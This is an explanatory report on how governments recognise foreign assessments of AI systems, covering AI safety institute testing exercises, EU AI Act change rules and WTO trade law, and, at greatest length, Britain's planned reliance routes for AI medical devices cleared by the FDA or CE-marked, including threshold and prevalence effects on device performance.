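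Government AI institutes are working on testing methods. In 2024 and 2025, members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran joint exercises in which several institutes tested the same models, including in different languages, and compared their results. These exercises resemble the joint audits that the FDA and European bodies carried out to build confidence. They fall short of work-sharing because most of the institutes are not regulators and no market approval depended on the exercises. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, cannot forbid a company to release a model. The EU takes part through its AI Office, which does have enforcement powers. If the AI Office and another regulator divided up the testing of a model and each used the results in its own decision, that would be work-sharing.

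### Models that change after assessment

Companies update AI systems much more often than they redesign lifts. An assessor may certify a face recognition system in March, and by June the company may have retrained the model, changed the match threshold or moved to another supplier's model. A foreign regulator that relies on the March certificate needs to know whether it still describes the product.

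The AI Act partly addresses systems that change after certification. It requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, but for a system that continues to learn after sale, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the documentation for the first assessment. Medical device regulators use change control plans in a similar way. A mutual recognition agreement could make each certificate valid for a named version and an agreed range of changes, and require the assessment body to tell both governments when a company makes changes outside that range, much as WHO does for changes to medicines.

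This works only if someone can detect the change. A digital fingerprint of the model file would show that a company had altered the model, but not that it had added new instructions, tools or data sources around the same file. The company may also depend on a supplier's components. The European Union now requires a written agreement under which the supplier gives the provider the information and technical access it needs to comply, with an exception for some open-source components. An MRA would have to give the foreign assessor access to that information as well. Even then, recognition could reduce the number of countries that repeat an assessment, but a company that makes substantial changes every month would still need a new one each time.

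### Goods or services

The TBT Agreement covers goods, and a camera with built-in face recognition software is clearly a good. If the manufacturer instead ran the software on servers in Tokyo and charged an airport for each search, that would look more like a service, which would come under a separate WTO treaty, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). The TBT Agreement's duty to accept foreign conformity assessment results whenever possible would then probably not apply. Recital 127 of the AI Act invokes the TBT Agreement for the Act as a whole, without distinguishing between goods and services.

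GATS also has a recognition clause, Article VII. It allows a member to recognise licences or certificates that another country has granted to a service supplier, either by agreement or on its own initiative. A member that does this must give other countries an adequate chance to negotiate comparable recognition, but no member has to recognise anyone. The clause covers suppliers, so it fits an audit of an organisation better than a test of a model.

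Whether an AI system counts as a good or a service matters less when countries want to cooperate. Article 39 of the AI Act requires an agreement with the EU but does not limit it to goods, so the EU and Japan could cover cloud software by including it in their annex. The classification matters more if the EU refuses, because Japan could use the TBT Agreement to press it over a certified camera but would have a much weaker case over a cloud service, even if both ran the same model. Governments negotiating AI annexes should therefore define the scope by what the system does, so that a company does not lose recognition when it moves its software from a device to a server.

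### Measuring capacity for recognition

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, rates 24 countries on 22 indicators. One indicator covers mutual recognition of certification, dispute resolution and cross-border enforcement together. Fewer than 30% of the countries reached its top two tiers, S and A, which in this index denote relatively stable arrangements.

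The indicator checks for six things:

- The national accreditation body has signed an IAF or ILAC recognition arrangement.
- The country has a regulatory cooperation agreement or joint statement with another country that involves AI.
- People can bring cross-border complaints or disputes about AI.
- Since 2024, authorities have worked with another country on AI investigations, enforcement or information.
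- Since 2024, courts or agencies have issued decisions about foreign AI providers.
- The country has compliance reviews or market-access rules for AI services from abroad.

Tier S requires all six. For tier A, a country needs both the joint work and the decisions about foreign providers, plus either the complaints channel or the market-access rules. A country can therefore reach tier A by exchanging information with a neighbour, fining a foreign chatbot company and accepting complaints, without recognising any foreign certificates. A country that has only the accreditation arrangement and an AI cooperation agreement gets the lowest tier, D, although it has more of what recognition requires than that tier A country.

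The accreditation item is also very general. A country can meet it because its accreditation body joined an arrangement for, say, food laboratories. The World Internet Conference uses a different indicator to check whether that body accredits certifiers of AI management systems. No item records whether a regulator has ever accepted a foreign test result, audit or certificate for an AI system. A better measure would count how often regulators accepted or refused these foreign results, and how many faults they later found in the systems they had accepted. It would also record the evidence behind each acceptance.

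## Authorising AI medical devices on the strength of a foreign approval

Medicine is the field where regulators come closest to routinely relying on foreign assessments of AI. An AI medical device is a medical device that is, or contains, software using AI for a medical purpose such as diagnosis. Hospitals use some of this software to flag suspected strokes on brain scans. Regulators have already approved many AI medical devices, so a regulator elsewhere has foreign approvals it can rely on. It can also use reliance programmes designed for other medical devices.

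### What regulators have aligned

In 2014, IMDRF published a framework that sorts medical software into four risk categories, from I (lowest) to IV (highest). The category depends on how serious the patient's condition is and how much the software's output contributes to the decision about care.

| Patient's condition | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives care | Software informs care |
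|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Not serious | II | I | I |

These categories give regulators a common vocabulary but have no legal force. Each country still has its own device classes. EU law puts most diagnostic software in a class that needs a notified body. Great Britain's rules come from an older EU directive, and companies there declare many AI products to be Class I, the lowest class, without outside assessment. A government-commissioned review criticised this in September 2026, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*.

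In January 2025, IMDRF published ten principles of good machine learning practice. Developers should, for example, keep training data separate from test data, test how well clinicians perform when using the software, and monitor models after release. The principles build on a list that the FDA, Health Canada and Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) issued together in 2021. In 2023, the same three regulators agreed principles for predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). A PCCP lists the changes a manufacturer may make to its software without a new full assessment, once a regulator has approved the plan. In 2024, the three regulators added principles on what manufacturers should tell users about AI devices.

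This cooperation helps the MHRA understand FDA decisions but does not oblige it to accept them. The principles also do not settle the hardest judgments. One principle is that test data should represent the intended patients, but it sets no limit on how many cancers the software may miss. A company can follow this principle with data from American patients and still know little about how the software performs on patients in Leeds.

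### When two devices count as the same

IMDRF's 2026 playbook recommends a set process for confirming that the device and its intended use "can be considered identical" to the version the reference regulator approved, with evidence and a justification for any differences. It suggests Brazil's definition of an "essentially identical" device as a model. Under that definition, the two versions must share:

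- technical specifications, including composition and physical, chemical, mechanical, electrical and biological properties
- indications and intended use
- manufacturer and manufacturing process
- results of safety and performance studies

Brazil's regulator wrote this list with physical products in mind. Two infusion pumps made of the same parts in the same factory will behave in much the same way, but two copies of an AI product can share a name, manufacturer and intended use while running different models. A regulator could still apply the definition by treating the software version, trained model and alarm threshold as technical specifications. The threshold is the score above which the software flags a patient, so changing it alters the number of patients flagged even if the model stays the same.

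The playbook also tells regulators to decide whether they will accept a decision that the reference regulator reached by relying on another regulator. Otherwise, several countries could approve a device that only one regulator had examined in full, and they would all repeat that regulator's mistakes.

### Great Britain's planned route

Great Britain is preparing a reliance scheme that would cover AI software. The UK's *Government response to the consultation on Medical Devices Regulations* (2025) sets out four routes for different kinds of device and approval. The government decided to go ahead with Routes 1, 3 and 4, but held back Route 2 and the parts of Routes 1 and 4 that concerned devices with the EU's CE mark. Route 1 is for the lowest-risk devices and relies on the manufacturer's own declaration. Route 4 matters most for AI software cleared in the United States.

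Suppose an American company sells software that looks for signs of lung cancer on chest X-rays, and the FDA has cleared it. The company would go through these steps:

1. **Eligibility.** The MHRA treats Australia, Canada, the EU and the United States as having comparable regulatory systems, so FDA clearance can qualify. The company must classify the product under British rules, whatever its class in America. If it disagrees with the approved body about the class, the Secretary of State decides.
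2. **Application.** The company applies to an approved body, with evidence of the FDA's decision.
3. **Software checks.** The approved body looks for differences between the American and British versions and examines the PCCP, if there is one.
4. **Certificate.** If satisfied, the approved body issues a certificate of international reliance.
5. **Registration.** The company registers the product with the MHRA. It needs labelling in English, a unique device identifier and a UK Responsible Person, who represents a foreign manufacturer in Britain.
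6. **Monitoring.** The company must follow British rules on surveillance after sale, which include reporting serious incidents to the MHRA.

This is an abridged review, because a British body still examines the product and can refuse it. The certificate would not cover Northern Ireland, where EU device law applies.

The scheme needs new legislation. In July 2025 the government promised to publish a draft within weeks and guidance on the requirements for software later. Published accounts differ on whether the scheme will open in 2027 or 2028, so a company planning a British launch should not yet depend on it.

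The government consulted on the scheme from November 2024 to January 2025 and received 287 responses. Seventy per cent supported Route 4, 20% opposed it and 10% had no opinion. Some critics thought the approved body would check too much, while others wanted a further technical review against Britain's own requirements. Businesses sent 162 of the responses, patient groups two and the NHS two. The result is therefore good evidence that industry wants the route, but very little evidence of what patients think of it.

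### Software cleared by comparison with an earlier device

The original proposal left out software that had reached the American market through the FDA's 510(k) process, which is how the FDA has authorised the great majority of AI medical devices.

Under 510(k), a company shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale, known as the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, but their technology may differ if the differences raise no new kinds of safety question and the evidence shows the new product is as safe and effective. The predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older device. Differences can add up over successive comparisons even when each one is reasonable, so a neural network's clearance may trace back to much simpler software. Many companies also obtain clearance without a new clinical trial. These features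 probably explain the exclusion.

In its response, the UK government agreed to admit 510(k) software if the manufacturer shows "entire equivalence" to the earlier device biologically, technically and clinically. This change had less support than Route 4 as a whole. 59% were in favour of the change, 19% were against and 22% had no opinion. Some opponents wanted more scrutiny of AI software. Some supporters thought that entire equivalence would be hard to show and that few companies might be able to use the route.

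They are probably right about AI. Biological equivalence matters little for software that never touches the body, but technical equivalence is difficult to establish between two neural networks. Two networks with the same purpose and average accuracy may still miss different patients, because one learned from few images taken on older scanners. To check for this, the approved body would need results from both products on the same cases, but the predicate often belongs to a competitor, who has no reason to help. The route may therefore mostly serve companies updating their own earlier products. Others would need a full British assessment or a CE mark.

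### Permanent recognition of the CE mark

Since leaving the EU, Great Britain has let companies sell CE-marked devices under temporary arrangements, which were due to end in June 2028 or June 2030 depending on the device. Many respondents to a consultation asked the government to make these arrangements permanent, and in October 2026 it decided to recognise CE-marked devices indefinitely.

This recognition is one-sided, since the EU does not accept British certificates. No British approved body reviews the European certificate, so a company with both a CE mark and FDA clearance would have little reason to apply under Route 4. British patients keep access to products that their hospitals already use, but the government has given up a check that it still considers necessary for American software. One argument for the difference is that a notified body assesses a device against requirements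 similar to Britain's own, whereas the FDA compares a 510(k) device with another product.

### Why an identical device can perform differently

Even a perfect sameness test would not show that a device works equally well in both countries, partly because of arithmetic. Software that detects tuberculosis on chest X-rays might have a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of people who have the disease, and a specificity of 90%, meaning that it clears 90% of people who do not.

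In the country that approved the software, 10% of the people tested have tuberculosis. For every 1,000 people tested, the software flags 90 of the 100 who are ill and 90 of the 900 who are healthy, so half of its alarms are correct.

In the relying country, only 1% have the disease. Of 1,000 people, 10 are ill and the software flags nine. It also flags 99 of the 990 healthy people. Now only nine of 108 alarms are correct, or about 8%. In general, with prevalence *p*, the share of correct alarms is:

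sensitivity × *p* ÷ [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)]

Doctors in the second country must follow up about 11 false alarms for every real case, and they may start to ignore the alarms. The software is no less accurate there in the usual sense, and it misses fewer people because fewer are ill. A regulator that knows the local prevalence can calculate the ratio of false alarms to real cases before approval.

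Sensitivity and specificity can also change, and that is harder to predict. De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance in Breast Cancer Screening*, tested a commercial AI product on past mammograms from a regional screening programme in the UK. At its preset threshold, the software would have recalled 48% of the women for further examination, whereas the screening service had recalled 5%. After the researchers adjusted the threshold to local data, the software's recall rate fell to 13%.

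The recall rate also roughly tripled after a software upgrade to the mammography machines, although nobody had changed the AI product. The researchers had to set a separate threshold for each version of the machines' software. With those thresholds, the AI would have flagged 277 of the 303 cancers that the screening service had found, and 47 of 138 cancers that came to light between screening rounds. The study shows that a potentially useful product can be unusable on its original settings. It can't show how often such failures happen, because it covers one product in one region and nobody acted on the AI's results.

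The study also shows a problem with the sameness test, because adjusting the threshold made the software suit the local clinic better but moved it away from its original settings. A regulator that insisted on identical settings would have kept the version that recalled half the women. A better rule would require the same model but approve a range of thresholds, with a test that each site must run before choosing one. A PCCP could set out both the range and the test.

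### Updates approved in one country

Updates can make two versions of the same product differ. Suppose the FDA clears the chest X-ray software with a PCCP that lets the company retrain the model on new images, as long as its accuracy on a fixed set of test cases does not fall. If the company retrains the model under that plan a year later, American law requires no new FDA submission, so the company has no new FDA decision to send to Britain.

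If the British approved body accepted the plan along with the original clearance, British hospitals would get improvements at the same time as American ones. But if all the test cases came from American hospitals, a new version could pass while performing worse on British patients. If the approved body rejected the plan, the company would have to maintain an old version for Britain, possibly with faults it had already fixed elsewhere. A sensible compromise is to accept the plan on condition that the company adds British cases to the test set and tells the approved body about each change.

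IMDRF advises regulators to decide in advance how they will learn about changes, recalls and withdrawals, since countries differ in what they require manufacturers to report. They must also decide whether a device stays eligible after it leaves the reference regulator's market. The reason for leaving matters, because a company may withdraw a safe product over poor sales.

### When the reference regulator changes its rules

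A reference regulator may relax its requirements after another country has begun to rely on it. If the regulator stops reviewing a type of product altogether, it no longer issues an approval, so the product can't use a reliance route that requires one. In January 2026, for example, the FDA revised its guidance to leave more clinical decision support software outside its active oversight.

If a foreign regulator starts asking for less evidence, the relying regulator may not notice, because the certificate looks the same as before. Indefinite recognition of the CE mark exposes Britain to this risk. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to EU device law that would put some software in lower risk classes. Under full recognition, such a change would affect British patients without any decision by the British government, unless the government had attached conditions to recognition.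 Abridged review gives more protection, because the approved body sees the file and may notice that it contains less evidence than before.

The playbook advises regulators to keep the power to change or end a reliance programme. To use that power well, they need someone to follow the reference regulator's rules and compare samples of its recent decisions with older ones. A government could also recognise approvals issued under a particular version of the foreign law and review its position when the law changes. This takes staff, but far fewer than reassessing every device.

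### Local testing, monitoring and conditional approval

A hospital can test software on its own stored images before using the results to treat anyone. The number of patients with the disease matters more than the total number tested. In a sample of 1,000 people with 1% prevalence, only ten are ill. If the software finds nine of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%. If it finds 90 out of 100, the range narrows to roughly 82% to 95%. Testers therefore usually add known cases, and must then use the real local prevalence to work out how many alarms will be false. Few hospitals can do this alone, so a national test set would save effort, provided developers could not train on it.

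Monitoring could have caught the later upgrade to the mammography machines, which testing before use would have missed. The simplest measure is the share of patients the software flags each week, which hospitals can calculate without waiting to learn who was ill. Missed cases are harder to detect. A cancer the software missed may be found two years later, and the doctor who finds it may not think to report a device fault. Hospitals need to link the software's results to later diagnoses to find these cases.

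Britain's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which the MHRA set up in September 2025, made related proposals a year later. The MHRA's *What the National Commission's recommendations mean for you* (2026) gives the Commission's central conclusion as a need for regulation that is "more proportionate, lifecycle-based and system-wide". The Commission found that AI products may perform differently in different settings, and that current rules make it hard to approve future changes in advance. HTN reports that the Commission called for more regular performance reports, a process for manufacturers to report declining performance, and fines for those that break the law. In the Commission's research, 65% of respondents wanted more done on surveillance after sale.

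The Commission also recommended staged authorisation, which the UK government's *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* compares to a learner driver's L-plates. A new model would start under close supervision and receive fuller authorisation after showing that it works safely in practice. The early sites would be healthcare providers that could show they were ready to manage AI. The government accepted all 44 of the Commission's recommendations on 6 October 2026, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). The MHRA also opened applications for a new phase of AI Airlock, its programme for testing how to regulate AI devices. This phase focuses on surveillance after sale, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026).

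HTN's account of the recommendations includes none on foreign approvals, but staged authorisation would suit devices that already have one. The MHRA could treat FDA clearance as sufficient for supervised use in a few hospitals, and grant full authorisation once those hospitals had reported local results. This would spare the MHRA the early assessment work and show how the device performs in British hospitals, which the FDA had no reason to examine. The national launch would be slower, and the first hospitals would have extra work, which the manufacturer could reasonably be asked to fund.

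The MHRA would have to apply the same conditions to CE-marked AI devices. Otherwise a company could avoid the supervised stage by obtaining a European certificate, even though that certificate may be based on no more evidence about British patients than an American approval.
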